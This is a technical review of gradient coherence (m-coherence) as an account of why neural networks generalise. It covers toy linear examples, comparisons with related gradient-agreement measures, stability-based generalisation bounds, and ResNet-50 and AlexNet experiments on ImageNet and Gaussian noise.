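In a sample of 50,000 examples the orthogonal limit is 0.00002, which makes α awkward to read. Multiplying it by the sample size gives m-coherence:

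mα = 1 + (Σ gᵢ · gⱼ over all i ≠ j) / (Σ ‖gᵢ‖² over all i).

The 1 is the effect of each example's step on its own loss, and the fraction is the effect on all the others, in the same units. Chatterjee and Zielinski read mα as the number of examples, itself included, that a step on one example helps on average. mα is m when the gradients are identical, 1 when they are orthogonal and 0 when they cancel. When it is between 0 and 1, a step on one example raises the total loss on the others, on average.

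This count adds up fractions of help, so an m-coherence of 20 in a sample of 50,000 might mean that each example fully helps 19 others, or that it helps all 49,999 others by about 0.04% each. An m-coherence of 1 can occur when the gradients are orthogonal, but also when positive and negative products balance, or when one gradient is so long that the rest hardly matter, as when all the others are zero.

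Zero gradients matter because an example's gradient shrinks towards zero as the network fits it. If only a fraction p of the examples have nonzero gradients, coherence over the whole sample is p times the coherence among those examples. Whole-sample coherence therefore tends to fall as training proceeds, even if the unfitted examples agree as much as before.

Measured coherence also depends on sample size. A sample usually overestimates the coherence of its population, and a sample of one always has a coherence of 1. With gradients of equal length, the expected coherence of a sample of m examples is α + (1 − α)/m, where α is the population value. Expected m-coherence is then 1 + (m − 1)α, which increases with sample size. Chatterjee and Zielinski checked this on ResNet-50 during ImageNet training, with samples of 50,000 and 100,000 images. The smaller sample gave slightly higher coherence,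 and m-coherence roughly scaled with the sample size. m-coherence values from samples of different sizes are therefore not comparable, and a statement such as "each example helps twenty others" is incomplete without the sample size.

### Two toy datasets

Chatterjee and Zielinski illustrate coherence with a linear model small enough to work through by hand. It has six weights and predicts y as w · x, with the loss ½(y − w · x)². They fit it to two datasets of five examples, training on the first four examples in each and holding out the fifth.

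| Example | "Real" inputs | "Random" inputs | Target y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 1 |
| 2 | (0, −1, 0, 0, 0, −1) | (0, −1, 0, 0, 0, 0) | −1 |
| 3 | (0, 0, −1, 0, 0, −1) | (0, 0, −1, 0, 0, 0) | −1 |
| 4 | (0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0) | 1 |
| 5 (held out) | (0, 0, 0, 0, −1, −1) | (0, 0, 0, 0, −1, 0) | −1 |

Each of the first five features is nonzero for only one example, so it can help fit only that example. The datasets differ in the sixth feature, which equals the target for every example in the "real" set and is always zero in the "random" set.

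The gradient for one example is −(y − w · x)x. Training starts with all weights at zero, and by symmetry the four training errors keep the same size, e, throughout. In examples 2 and 3 the negative target and the negative inputs cancel, so the four gradients in the "real" set are

g₁ = −e(1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1)
g₂ = −e(0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1)
g₃ = −e(0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1)
g₄ = −e(0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1),

and their average is

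g = −e(¼, ¼, ¼, ¼, 0, 1).

The average gradient has squared length e²(4/16 + 1) = 1.25e², and each individual gradient has squared length 2e². Coherence is therefore 1.25/2 = 5/8, and m-coherence is 4 × 5/8 = 2.5. We get the same figure by counting how many examples a step on example 1 helps. The step lowers example 1's own loss by an amount proportional to g₁ · g₁ = 2e², and the loss on each of the other three by an amount proportional to e², which is half as much. It therefore helps the equivalent of 1 + 3 × ½ = 2.5 examples.

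In the "random" set, the sixth entry of every gradient is zero. The average gradient is −e(¼, ¼, ¼, ¼, 0, 0), with squared length e²/4, and each gradient has squared length e². Coherence is the ratio of these squared lengths, 1/4, the orthogonal limit for four examples, and m-coherence is 1.

The trained weights follow from the same averages. In the "real" set, the sixth weight moves four times as far at each step as any of the first four, so training ends at w = (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0, 0.8). The model then predicts −0.8 for the held-out example, whose target is −1, so the loss on that example falls from 0.5 to 0.02. In the "random" set, training ends at w = (1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0). The model still predicts 0 for the held-out example, so the loss stays at 0.5.

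The weights (1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0) would also have fitted the "real" training examples perfectly, by memorising them, but gradient descent from zero reached a solution that relies mostly on the shared feature.

Chatterjee and Zielinski built the example so that the shared feature also predicts the held-out target. If that target were 1 instead of −1, coherence over the training examples would still be 5/8, but training would raise the held-out loss from 0.5 to 1.62. Agreement among training examples is evidence about unseen examples only if both come from the same source.

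### Measuring coherence with batch normalisation

Coherence is easy to compute directly in a network without batch normalisation. A program calculates one example's gradient at a time, adds it to one running sum and its squared length to another, then discards the gradient. This method doesn't work for ResNet-50 because that network uses batch normalisation.

In earlier work, Chatterjee and Zielinski normalised with the fixed averages that the network uses after training, which gives each image its own gradient. They found that the stored averages lag behind when the network changes quickly, which greatly inflated the coherence they measured. Fixed averages also leave out the part of the gradient that comes from an image's effect, through the batch mean and variance, on the loss of the other images in its batch. Updating the averages before each measurement would fix the lag, but they saw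 no easy way to restore the missing part.

They turned instead to the gradients of whole mini-batches, which are well defined with or without batch normalisation. Let α(V) be the coherence of the per-example gradients and α(W) the coherence of the gradients of batches of k examples. Averaging k independently drawn gradients leaves their expected value at g but divides their spread around it by k. The average squared length of a batch gradient is therefore

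‖g‖² + (E[‖gᵢ‖²] − ‖g‖²)/k.

Dividing ‖g‖² by this quantity gives

α(W) = kα(V) / (1 + (k − 1)α(V)),

and solving for the per-example coherence gives

α(V) = α(W) / (k − (k − 1)α(W)).

If per-example coherence is 0.0004 (an m-coherence of 20 in a sample of 50,000), batches of 100 will have a coherence of about 0.0385. This is nearly a hundred times higher because averaging removes most of what is peculiar to single examples. The formula converts 0.0385 back to 0.0004. Anyone who treats batch gradients as per-example gradients will greatly overestimate how much the examples agree.

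The derivation assumes that each batch is drawn at random with replacement, so the same image can appear twice. Actual training goes through a shuffled dataset without replacement. The difference is small if the batch is a small part of the sample. When gradients are orthogonal, for example, the formula gives 1/(m − k + 1) instead of 1/m, so with 50,000 images and batches of 256, m-coherence would come out as 1.005 instead of 1.

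Chatterjee and Zielinski tested the method on AlexNet, which has no batch normalisation, so coherence can be measured both directly and from batches. On ImageNet, the two figures were virtually identical throughout training. This shows that sampling without replacement introduces little error, but it can't validate the figures for ResNet-50, where no direct measurement is available. The formula also assumes that a batch gradient is the average of k independent per-example gradients, and batch normalisation makes those gradients depend on one another. A coherence figure for ResNet-50 is best read as the value that independent per-example gradients would need to produce the observed agreement between batches.

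The batch method is also much cheaper, since it needs only gradients that training computes anyway.

### Other measures of agreement

Several groups proposed measures of gradient agreement at about the same time, for different purposes. The measures differ mainly in how they treat the length of a gradient and in whether they average over all pairs of gradients or use only the pair that agrees least.

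Fort, Nowak and colleagues (2019), in *Stiffness*, compared examples two at a time, leaving out each example's pairing with itself. Cosine stiffness is the average cosine of the angle between two gradients,

S_cos = mean over i ≠ j of gᵢ · gⱼ / (‖gᵢ‖ ‖gⱼ‖),

and sign stiffness is the average sign of their dot product,

S_sign = mean over i ≠ j of sign(gᵢ · gⱼ).

Sign stiffness is the share of pairs that help each other minus the share that harm each other. Sign and cosine stiffness both ignore gradient length, and sign stiffness also ignores the size of the angle. Ignoring length keeps a few very long gradients from dominating the average, but an image the network has almost fitted, whose gradient barely moves the weights, counts as much as one it gets badly wrong. When all gradients have the same length, mα = 1 + (m − 1)S_cos, so cosine stiffness and coherence carry the same information.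 In the "real" toy set, S_cos is ½, so mα is again 2.5.

Stiffness can show which examples' gradients agree. Fort and colleagues trained a small residual network on the hundred classes of CIFAR-100 and averaged the stiffness of image pairs class by class. It was highest within a class, as expected, but it was also higher than usual between classes in the same broader category, even though the network had never received the category labels. A single coherence figure for the whole dataset would not show this structure. Fort and colleagues avoided the difficulty with batch normalisation by leaving it out of their networks.

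Gradient confusion is a measure of conflict. Sankararaman, De and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Neural Network Overparameterization on Gradient Confusion*, wanted to know why some architectures train faster than others. A set of examples has a confusion bound ζ ≥ 0 if

gᵢ · gⱼ ≥ −ζ for every pair i ≠ j.

The bound depends only on the worst pair. It also depends on gradient length, and so on the arbitrary scale of the loss, but it doesn't measure positive agreement. Confusion is zero whether gradients are identical or orthogonal, so it is zero for both toy datasets. The measure is useful for studying training speed, because examples that don't interfere with each other are easy to fit whether or not they share anything. It is of little use for telling shared patterns from memorisation.

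In their experiments, Sankararaman and colleagues used the cosine instead of the raw dot product. After each epoch they drew 100 pairs of 128-image mini-batches and computed the cosine between the gradients in each pair. Confusion rose with depth and fell with width, and in very deep networks it stayed low only with both skip connections and batch normalisation. Batch gradients agree more than single-example gradients do, so these figures aren't directly comparable with per-example measurements.

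The closest relative of coherence is gradient diversity, which Yin, Pananjady and colleagues (2017), in *Gradient Diversity*, defined as

Δ = Σ ‖gᵢ‖² / ‖Σ gᵢ‖².

Chatterjee and Zielinski call gradient diversity, Δ, the reciprocal of α. Strictly, it is the reciprocal of m-coherence, because Yin and colleagues use sums where coherence uses averages. It is 1/m for identical gradients and 1 for orthogonal ones. *GIFT* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning for reasoning models, restates the definition with a proof that the value for orthogonal gradients is 1 whatever their lengths. Yin and colleagues' batch-size bound, mΔ, does equal 1/α. They proved that SGD with batches up to about this size makes as much progress per example as SGD with single examples, up to a constant factor. They see disagreement as an advantage, because computing many gradients at once is of little use if they are nearly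 the same. Diversity keeps the same information about length as coherence, but it grows without limit as the average gradient approaches zero.

Mehta, Cutkosky and Neyshabur (2020), in *Extreme Memorization via Scale of Initialization*, report a result that counts against diversity as a guide to generalisation. They made two-layer networks memorise real, correctly labelled images by starting training from larger weights. Gradient diversity did not correlate with how well these networks generalised. Since m-coherence is its reciprocal, it would put the same networks in exactly the reverse order, so it would probably have done no better. The measure that Mehta and colleagues substituted is

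Ω = (mean over i ≠ j of gᵢ · gⱼ) / (E[‖g‖])².

Ω leaves out self-pairs and divides by the square of the average gradient length, whereas α divides by the average squared length. When computed within each class and then averaged across classes, Ω tracked test accuracy. For m gradients of equal length, Ω equals (mα − 1)/(m − 1), so the change of formula may matter less than the restriction to one class at a time.

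The gradient signal-to-noise ratio, or GSNR, applies to one parameter at a time. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Why Neural Networks Generalize Well Through GSNR of Parameters*, define it for parameter j as

rⱼ = (mean of gradient entry j)² / (variance of gradient entry j),

taken over examples. For a single parameter, coherence is r/(1 + r), so the two measures are equivalent at that level. In the "real" toy set, each of the first four weights has r = 1/3 and a coherence of 1/4. The sixth weight has the same gradient for every example, so its variance is zero, r is infinite and coherence is 1. The measures part ways when researchers summarise a whole network. Liu and colleagues average r over all parameters equally, which discards how large each parameter's gradients are, whereas coherence gives more weight to parameters with large gradients.

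Liu and colleagues found that, on CIFAR images with true labels, average GSNR started low, rose early in training and stayed high. Over the same period, the average share of examples whose gradients for a parameter had the same sign rose from about 50% to 56%. With randomised labels, GSNR stayed low throughout. Even a slight majority adds up in the average gradient when repeated over thousands of examples, while entries that are equally often positive and negative mostly cancel. *On the Difficulty of Learning a Meta-network for Training Data Selection* (2026) reports that later researchers have used GSNR as a rule of thumb for tasks such as choosing network architectures, but still describes this line of work as relatively underexplored.

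The table gives the value of each measure on the toy datasets and shows how the computation grows with the number of examples, m.

| Measure | Formula | "Real" set | "Random" set | Growth of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence, α | ‖E[g]‖² / E[‖g‖²] | 5/8 | 1/4 | m |
| Cosine stiffness | mean cosine, i ≠ j | 1/2 | 0 | m² over pairs, m if rewritten |
| Sign stiffness | mean sign of gᵢ · gⱼ, i ≠ j | 1 | 0 | m² |
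| Gradient confusion | smallest ζ ≥ 0 with all gᵢ · gⱼ ≥ −ζ | 0 | 0 | m² |
| Gradient diversity, Δ | Σ‖gᵢ‖² / ‖Σgᵢ‖² | 2/5 | 1 | m |
| GSNR, first weight | mean² / variance | 1/3 | 1/3 | m |

A sample of 50,000 examples contains about 1.25 billion pairs, so measures that need every pair are practical only for small samples. Fort and colleagues typically used about 500 images for datasets with ten classes and 3,000 for CIFAR-100. Chatterjee and Zielinski list needing less computation as one of the main advantages of coherence. The cosine version of stiffness can also be computed without comparing every pair, although Mehta and colleagues say it appears to require this. After each gradient is rescaled to length 1, the sum of the cosines between different examples, counting each pair twice, is the squared length of the summed gradients minus the number of examples, m. A program can compute this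 in one pass. This shortcut doesn't work for the sign version or the worst pair.

### Comparing gradients with the weights

A more recent measure avoids pairs altogether by comparing every gradient with the same reference vector. Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis (2025), in *Gradient-Weight Alignment as a Train-Time Proxy for Generalization in Classification Tasks*, use the network's current weights, w, as the reference. The score of example i is the cosine between w and the downhill direction −gᵢ:

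γᵢ = (−gᵢ · w) / (‖gᵢ‖ ‖w‖).

A positive score means that a step on the example would push the weights further in the direction they already have. The idea comes from a theoretical result that, for perfectly classifiable data, the weights and the downhill gradient eventually point the same way. Gradient-weight alignment, or GWA, combines the scores of all examples into

GWA = (mean of γ) / (excess kurtosis of γ + 1.2).

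Excess kurtosis is high when a few extreme values account for much of a distribution's spread, and zero for a Gaussian. Dividing by it lowers GWA when a small number of unusual examples have extreme scores. The 1.2 is there to keep the denominator from becoming negative. Like cosine stiffness, GWA discards gradient length.

Hölzl and colleagues compute the scores from the last layer only, where the gradient follows from a simple formula, and collect them over an epoch while training continues. This takes little extra time, about 2.5 seconds per epoch for a vision transformer on ImageNet. When they included earlier layers, the gradients were closer to orthogonal to the weights and the signal weakened. Because GWA uses only the last layer, it can detect memorisation in earlier layers only through its effects on that layer.

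GWA worked well as a signal for when to stop training on data with some wrong labels. Hölzl and colleagues tested it on a version of CIFAR-10 with labelling mistakes made by human annotators. During a run that overfitted, GWA had a rank correlation of 0.97 with validation accuracy but only 0.56 with training accuracy.

Hölzl and colleagues also trained on CIFAR-10 with entirely random labels, where validation accuracy stayed at the level of guessing. At first the mean score was near zero and kurtosis was high. When the network began to memorise, the mean rose quickly, kurtosis dropped and GWA increased sharply, though it should have stayed near zero if it simply measured generalisation. Later GWA declined, although the mean score remained high. They regard this rise and decline as the mark of memorisation, since GWA changed more smoothly on true labels. But a single reading near the peak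 could easily be mistaken for successful learning.

The toy datasets suggest one reason why gradients can align with the weights even when there is nothing to learn. During training, every example in the "real" set scores about 0.79. Every example in the "random" set scores 0.5, although the gradients are orthogonal. The weights started at zero, so they are the sum of the steps taken, and each example is aligned with its own contribution to that sum. With m orthogonal examples, this effect gives a score of only 1/√m, which is tiny for a dataset the size of CIFAR-10, so it can't account for the whole rise that Hölzl and colleagues observed. It does show that gradients can align with the weights without agreeing with each other.

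## The argument from agreeing gradients to generalisation

A decision tree, which classifies an example by applying a series of tests to its features, can fit random labels and still generalise when trained on real ones. This is because the algorithm that builds the tree keeps splitting the training set into groups of similar examples, and where it finds no similarity, each example ends up on its own branch. Chatterjee (2020), in *Coherent Gradients*, proposed that gradient descent does something similar, fitting examples through common patterns where they exist and individually where they don't. Since examples interact only through the average gradient, any mechanism that detects common patterns has to work through that average.

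The argument, which Chatterjee and Zielinski later developed further, has five steps:

1. The average gradient is strongest in directions where many per-example gradients agree.
2. Training therefore moves the parameters furthest in those directions.
3. Movement in those directions hardly depends on any single example.
4. Training that moves mainly in such directions is stable, meaning that replacing one training example changes the learned model little.
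5. Stable training generalises.

### Strong and weak directions

Suppose the gradient of each example i is the sum of a part s that all examples share and a private part pᵢ, at right angles to s and to every other private part. With two examples, the gradients add up to 2s + p₁ + p₂, so the shared direction is twice as strong as either private one. With m examples, the average is

s + (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₘ)/m.

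If the private parts all have length ‖p‖, their average over m examples has length ‖p‖/√m. With 50,000 examples, a shared part only 0.45% as long as one private part contributes as much to the average as all the private parts together. So the shared part can make up most of a training step even when the agreement between any two examples is too slight to notice.

This arithmetic assumes that the gradients have similar lengths. One very long gradient could dominate the average without support from any other example, so a "strong" direction has to mean one that many examples support. Chatterjee and Zielinski state this assumption and acknowledge that it fails as training proceeds.

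In plain gradient descent, the parameters move furthest in the strong directions by definition, because each step is the average gradient times the learning rate. This may not hold for optimisers such as Adam, which rescale the gradient separately for each parameter. Even plain gradient descent moves the parameters some way in the weak directions. In the linear model fitted to the "real" toy dataset, the shared weight ends up only four times as large as each private one.

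Extra layers can increase this advantage. Chatterjee and Zielinski replaced each weight of the toy model with a product of two weights, uⱼwⱼ. The gradient for uⱼ is proportional to wⱼ, and the gradient for wⱼ is proportional to uⱼ, so whichever product is ahead also grows faster. If every weight starts at 0.01 and the steps are small, the two weights for the shared feature each grow by a factor of about 100, while the weights for each private feature grow by only the fourth root of that, about 3.2. The products end at roughly 0.999 for the shared feature and 0.001 for each private one, a ratio of about a thousand to one.

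Chatterjee looked for the same preference in a network with one hidden layer, trained on MNIST with 25%, 50% or 75% of the labels shuffled. Correctly labelled digits have more in common than mislabelled ones, so their gradients should reinforce each other more and the network should fit them sooner. The network did fit them sooner at all three noise levels. At 25% and 50%, the correctly labelled digits also accounted for most of the fall in loss during the first few steps, after which the mislabelled ones contributed more. These shares are estimates from 400 per-example gradients at 600 of the network's weights. In a related comparison over the first ten steps, Chatterjee calls the difference "somewhat significant but not overwhelmingly so".

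### What happens when one example changes

If a new example replaces example i, the shared part s of the average gradient stays the same, but the direction pᵢ disappears. The loss on the old example still falls, because the step along s lowers it. If the gradients have no shared part, training on the new set does not lower the loss on the old example.

Chatterjee extends this argument from a single step to a whole training run by induction. The starting weights don't depend on the training data. If the first step follows strong directions, replacing one example barely changes the resulting weights, so the other examples' gradients at the next step barely change either. The same reasoning then applies to the next step. Each step along a weak direction makes the weights depend more on individual examples.

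Chatterjee and Zielinski conclude that, with a small enough learning rate, the generalisation gap can never shrink as training continues. Their own "real" toy dataset is a counterexample. As the training error e falls from 1 to 0, the error on the held-out example is 0.2 + 0.8e, so the gap in loss is

½[(0.2 + 0.8e)² − e²].

It rises from zero to about 0.056, then falls to 0.02. The induction puts an upper bound on how fast training becomes unstable, but it can't rule out that later steps restore some stability.

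### Stability and the generalisation gap

To measure stability, train once on a set S, and once on a copy in which a new example zᵢ′ replaces zᵢ. Then compare the loss on zᵢ after the two runs. Expected stability is the average of

(loss on zᵢ after training without it) − (loss on zᵢ after training with it)

over all positions i and over random draws of the examples. A value near zero means that training on an example makes little difference to the loss on it.

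Chatterjee and Zielinski prove, following earlier work on stability, that this quantity equals the expected generalisation gap, which is the difference between test loss and training loss. The network trained without zᵢ has not seen that example, so the first term is on average the test loss. The second term is on average the training loss.

Stability therefore guarantees a small generalisation gap but not accuracy, since even an untrained network is perfectly stable. Because stability and a small gap are the same quantity, stability can't by itself explain why a network generalises. The explanation has to come from whatever makes training stable, which on this account is the agreement between gradients.

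### The gap that one step opens

For the first training step, a short calculation shows what agreement contributes. Let α be the coherence of the gradients in the population from which the examples come, G their average squared length and η the learning rate. For a small step, the average fall in loss is

ηGα on an unseen example, and
ηG[α + (1 − α)/m] on a training example.

The additional term arises because each training example supplied 1/m of the step. The step therefore creates a gap of ηG(1 − α)/m. When α is small, as it is in practice, agreement hardly changes this gap, but it makes the step lower the loss on all examples by much more. With an expected m-coherence of 40, about 97.5% of the improvement on the training set carries over to unseen examples. The share is 80% with an m-coherence of 5 and zero at the orthogonal limit.

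Liu and colleagues call this share the one-step generalisation ratio. They showed that it is close to 1 when the gradient signal-to-noise ratio is high, provided that training and test gradients follow the same distribution. Chatterjee and Zielinski point out that this condition fails later in training, once the network has fitted its training examples and their gradients differ from those of unseen examples.

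The calculation suggests a more precise version of the argument, in which coherent gradients let training reach a low loss in fewer steps, so a smaller generalisation gap builds up. Proving something like this for a whole run requires tracking how the effect of a single example grows from step to step.

### Why a bound that ignores the data cannot work

Hardt, Recht and Singer (2016) had already analysed that effect in *Train faster, generalize better*. As Chatterjee and Zielinski describe it, their analysis assumes that each batch holds one example and that the learning rate decays in proportion to 1/t, where t is the step number. SGD then uses each example so rarely, and with such small steps, that no example can affect the final model much. The resulting upper bound on the generalisation gap grows with the number of steps. Kuzborskij and Lampert (2018) tightened the bound by accounting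 for the curvature of the loss at the starting weights, but their proof requires SGD to use each example at most once.

The 2016 bound doesn't depend on the content of the training data, so it is the same for true and random labels when the number of examples, steps and learning rates are the same. On CIFAR-10, the small Inception network of Zhang and colleagues had a gap between training and test accuracy of about 90 points with random labels and 14 with true ones. A bound that covers both cases must allow a gap of about 90 points, so it can't explain why the gap with true labels was only 14. Chatterjee concludes that stability bounds for SGD that don't depend on the training data "must be vacuous", and credits Zhang and colleagues with the same observation.

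The bound is still correct under its own assumptions. A network that trains for only a few steps doesn't have time to memorise random labels. But networks that do memorise them have trained on each example many times, and the same networks can generalise after training just as long on true labels.

### The bound of 2022

Chatterjee and Zielinski added coherence to the 2016 analysis. Their bound is

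|gap| ≤ (L²/m) · Σₜ ηₜ · Pₜ · √(2(1 − α(wₜ₋₁))),

with the sum running over the training steps t = 1, …, T, and

Pₜ = (1 + ηₜ₊₁β)(1 + ηₜ₊₂β) … (1 + η_Tβ).

The symbols have the following meanings:

- gap is the expected difference between training and test loss over random training sets of m examples.
- ηₜ is the learning rate at step t, and wₜ₋₁ the weights just before that step.
- α(w) is the coherence of the population's gradients at weights w.
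- L is an upper limit on the length of any per-example gradient, and so on how fast the loss can change as the weights move.
- β limits how fast gradients change. If the weights move a distance d, no example's gradient changes by more than βd.
- Pₜ is the most by which later steps can magnify a difference that arises at step t. For the last step it equals 1.

The proof compares two training runs that differ in one example, with zᵢ in the first and zᵢ′ in the second. Both start from the same weights and draw their batches in the same order. Let δₜ be the distance between their weights after step t, so δ₀ = 0.

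The distance can grow in two ways. Once the weights differ, the same example has slightly different gradients in the two runs, which multiplies the distance by at most 1 + ηₜβ. And when a batch includes the example that differs, the runs take different steps. With batches of size b,

δₜ ≤ (1 + ηₜβ) · δₜ₋₁ + (ηₜ/b) · ‖g(zᵢ) − g(zᵢ′)‖,

where g(z) is the gradient on example z at the first run's weights wₜ₋₁. The last term applies only if the batch includes position i. This has probability b/m, so on average the factor ηₜ/b becomes ηₜ/m and the batch size drops out. The bound therefore also covers full-batch gradient descent, which the 2016 analysis did not.

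Coherence limits how far apart the two gradients can be. For two gradients g and g′ drawn independently from the same population,

E[‖g − g′‖²] = 2(E[‖g‖²] − ‖E[g]‖²) = 2(1 − α) · E[‖g‖²].

The average distance is therefore at most L√(2(1 − α)). Summing the contributions of all steps, each multiplied by its Pₜ, bounds the final distance between the weights. Multiplying that bound by L bounds the difference in loss on zᵢ, and hence the gap.

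One step of the proof appears to need more support. The formula for the distance between gradients assumes that both examples are independent of the weights. This is true of zᵢ′, but the first run's weights depend on zᵢ once it has trained on that example. Late in training, the network may have fitted zᵢ, so that the gradient for zᵢ is close to zero while the gradient for an unseen example is still large.

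### How little the bound distinguishes

If all gradients are identical, α is 1 and the bound is zero, which is correct because swapping one example for another then changes nothing. Measured coherence is far below 1. The table shows how the bound's coherence term varies with m-coherence in a sample of 50,000, and how much of the first step's improvement carries over to unseen examples.

| m-coherence | α | √(2(1 − α)) | Share carried over at the first step |
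|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00002 | 1.4142 | 0% |
| 5 | 0.0001 | 1.4141 | 80% |
| 40 | 0.0008 | 1.4136 | 97.5% |
| 5,000 | 0.1 | 1.3416 | over 99.9% |
| 37,500 | 0.75 | 0.7071 | over 99.9% |

Going from orthogonal gradients to an m-coherence of 40 lowers the bound by 0.04%. To halve the bound, each example would have to help about 37,500 of the 50,000 examples. Part of the reason is that the generalisation gap opened by a single step depends very little on α. Coherence changes how many steps the network needs, which the bound takes as given.

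The bound is also very loose. If ηβ were 0.01 throughout a run of 10,000 steps, the magnification factor for the first step would be about 10⁴³. Chatterjee and Zielinski describe the bound as "only useful in a qualitative sense". They attribute some of the looseness to L and β and some to using a single coherence figure for the whole network, and they conjecture that measuring coherence layer by layer would give a tighter bound.

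The bound falls with more examples, fewer steps and higher coherence. It also gives more weight to coherence early in training, because all the later steps can magnify an early difference between the two runs. But Pₜ is a worst case, so the bound doesn't show that early differences grow like this in a real network.

### Good generalisation without coherence

In this account, coherence leads to stability, which leads to generalisation. But good generalisation doesn't imply coherence, because the generalisation gap can also be small when training is short or when there are many examples (the bound contains the factor 1/m).

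Chatterjee and Zielinski fitted a straight line to 100 points scattered around y = 2x + 3. Each example helped about 40 others when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, but at most 5 when it was 10. Yet a line has only two parameters, so it can't closely follow the noise in 100 points. Even with the larger noise, the expected gap between training and test squared error is only about 4% of the noise variance.

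A network whose gradients have low coherence may therefore still generalise well. Comparing the coherence of two training runs is most informative when they use the same number of examples and similar amounts of training.

### Changing the starting weights but not the data

Comparisons between real and random data change the dataset, so some other difference between the datasets might explain the changes in both the gradients and the generalisation gap. Mehta and colleagues kept the images and their true labels and varied only the scale of the starting weights. Their main network had one hidden layer of 1,024 units with sine activation. They drew the first layer's starting weights from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ and trained with plain SGD on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers).

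As σ increased, the network still fitted its training set perfectly, but its test accuracy fell to chance. The agreement between gradients within each class, measured by Ω, also fell.

Their explanation begins with the hidden layer. For two images x and x′, let r and r′ be the lists of values that the h hidden units take before training. Averaged over random starting weights, the dot product of these lists satisfies

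|E[r · r′]| ≤ h · exp(−σ²‖x − x′‖²/2).

If the distance between the images is 10, the exponential is about 0.6 at σ = 0.1 and 2 × 10⁻²² at σ = 1. With a large σ, even similar photographs have nearly unrelated hidden values. The gradients for the second layer are proportional to those values, so they are nearly unrelated too. This fits Chatterjee's earlier point that, in the coherent-gradients argument, the similarity of examples depends on the current state of the network as well as on the data.

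Mehta and colleagues tested whether a badly chosen learning rate had caused the poor generalisation, because large starting weights also have small gradients relative to their size and so barely move during training. At large σ, the network still memorised across a wide range of first-layer learning rates, and a four-layer network behaved the same way.

The effect was weaker with the more common ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero. Test accuracy fell as σ grew but levelled off above chance, and gradient agreement also fell less. Scaling up the weights of a ReLU layer only scales up its output, so Mehta and colleagues trace the effect to the loss function. When the outputs are close to zero, the network gives each of the ten classes a probability of 0.1, so every image of a class has the same error at the output, −0.9 for the correct class and 0.1 for each of the others.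 When the outputs are very large, the network puts nearly all its probability on one class. Images it classifies correctly have almost no error, and the errors for the rest depend on which wrong class it predicted.

The relationship also did not hold at very small scales. Below a certain σ, further reductions still made the hidden values more alike across images but no longer improved generalisation.

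These experiments support a link between agreement and generalisation that doesn't depend on the labels, but they don't show that low agreement caused the memorisation, because σ also affects how far the weights move and what function the network computes before training. The link also held for agreement within classes, whereas the 2022 bound uses coherence over all examples.

### Hard examples late in training

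The argument is most convincing at the start of training, when the network gets most examples wrong and they all have sizeable gradients. Carbonnelle (2022), in *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior*, objects that the intuition "only holds at the very beginning of training". Once the network classifies the ordinary examples correctly, their gradients shrink. A small group of hard examples can then determine most of the average, so the strongest direction is no longer one that most examples support.

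Carbonnelle's evidence comes from artificial data with 15,000 training examples in two classes, each made up of 15 clusters. An example counted as hard if noise had made it resemble the opposite class more than its own. In a network with one hidden layer, the loss on the hard examples rose during the first few steps while the loss on the others fell. By about the sixth step, the hard examples accounted for half of the total loss. Carbonnelle measured shares of the loss, which are only a rough guide to shares of the gradient.

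Chatterjee's MNIST experiment also supports this, since at the lower noise levels the mislabelled digits soon accounted for most of the fall in loss. Chatterjee and Zielinski accept that fewer and fewer examples dominate as training goes on, and they see this as a cause of overfitting and a reason to stop training early. But many networks generalise well even when trained until they fit every example, and the argument holds for these networks only if the early steps determine most of what they learn.

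It is also unclear whether a few dominant examples must lead to memorisation. Carbonnelle's network reached 96.1% test accuracy, although hard examples made up a large part of its loss from early on. Carbonnelle suggests that the hard examples helped by pushing individual hidden units to specialise in particular clusters. When the training data had less noise, and therefore fewer hard examples, the units did not specialise and test accuracy was lower.

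## Gradient agreement in ResNet-50 and AlexNet on real and random data

If gradient agreement separates learning from memorising, a network's per-example gradients should agree more on photographs than on data with no pattern to learn. Chatterjee and Zielinski tested this by tracking m-coherence, a measure of gradient agreement, while networks trained on either ImageNet or a copy with the photographs replaced by Gaussian noise. ResNet-50's gradients agreed more on the photographs than on the noise, as expected, but AlexNet's agreed strongly even on the noise.

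### ResNet-50

The researchers trained ResNet-50 using SGD with a constant learning rate of 0.5 and batches of 4,096 images, without momentum, weight decay, dropout or data augmentation. They saved a copy of the network each time the mini-batch loss fell 1% below its previous low, which gives about 69 copies for every halving of the loss. For each copy they computed m-coherence on 50,000 training images and on 50,000 test images. Because the network fits photographs in fewer epochs than noise, they compared the two runs at equal training loss as well as after equal numbers of epochs.

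ResNet-50 reached near-perfect training accuracy on both datasets, and in both runs m-coherence started and ended near 1. On photographs it climbed to about 40 within the first few epochs and stayed around 20 while the loss fell. On noise it rose only slightly and usually remained below 5.

Even an m-coherence of 40 means that the gradients of two images agree only very slightly on average. If all the gradients had the same length, it would correspond to an average cosine of about 0.0008, or an angle of 89.96 degrees. Such slight agreement matters only because there are so many images. The same cosine would give an m-coherence of about 1,000 over the full training set of 1.28 million, and the same scaling would raise a value of 5 on noise to about 100. Chatterjee and Zielinski describe the gradients of the 50,000 noise images as "more or less orthogonal", which is fair for a sample of that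 size but may not hold for the full training set.

The value of 40 also doesn't show how much of this help comes from images in the same class. The sample contains about 50 images from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so help from an image's own class alone could produce that value. Mehta and colleagues computed agreement within each class partly because measures over all pairs don't distinguish between classes. Chatterjee and Zielinski prefer a measure that doesn't use classes because it also applies to networks that predict numbers or generate text.

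### AlexNet

Chatterjee and Zielinski then repeated the experiment with AlexNet, at a learning rate of 0.01. On noise, m-coherence peaked at 40, as high as ResNet-50's peak on photographs, and stayed high for a long time. On photographs, AlexNet's m-coherence peaked much earlier in training, at more than twice that value.

| Network | Training images | Peak m-coherence (sample of 50,000) | Coherence, α |
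|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Photographs | about 40 | 0.0008 |
| ResNet-50 | Noise | usually below 5 | below 0.0001 |
| AlexNet | Photographs | above 80 | above 0.0016 |
| AlexNet | Noise | about 40 | 0.0008 |

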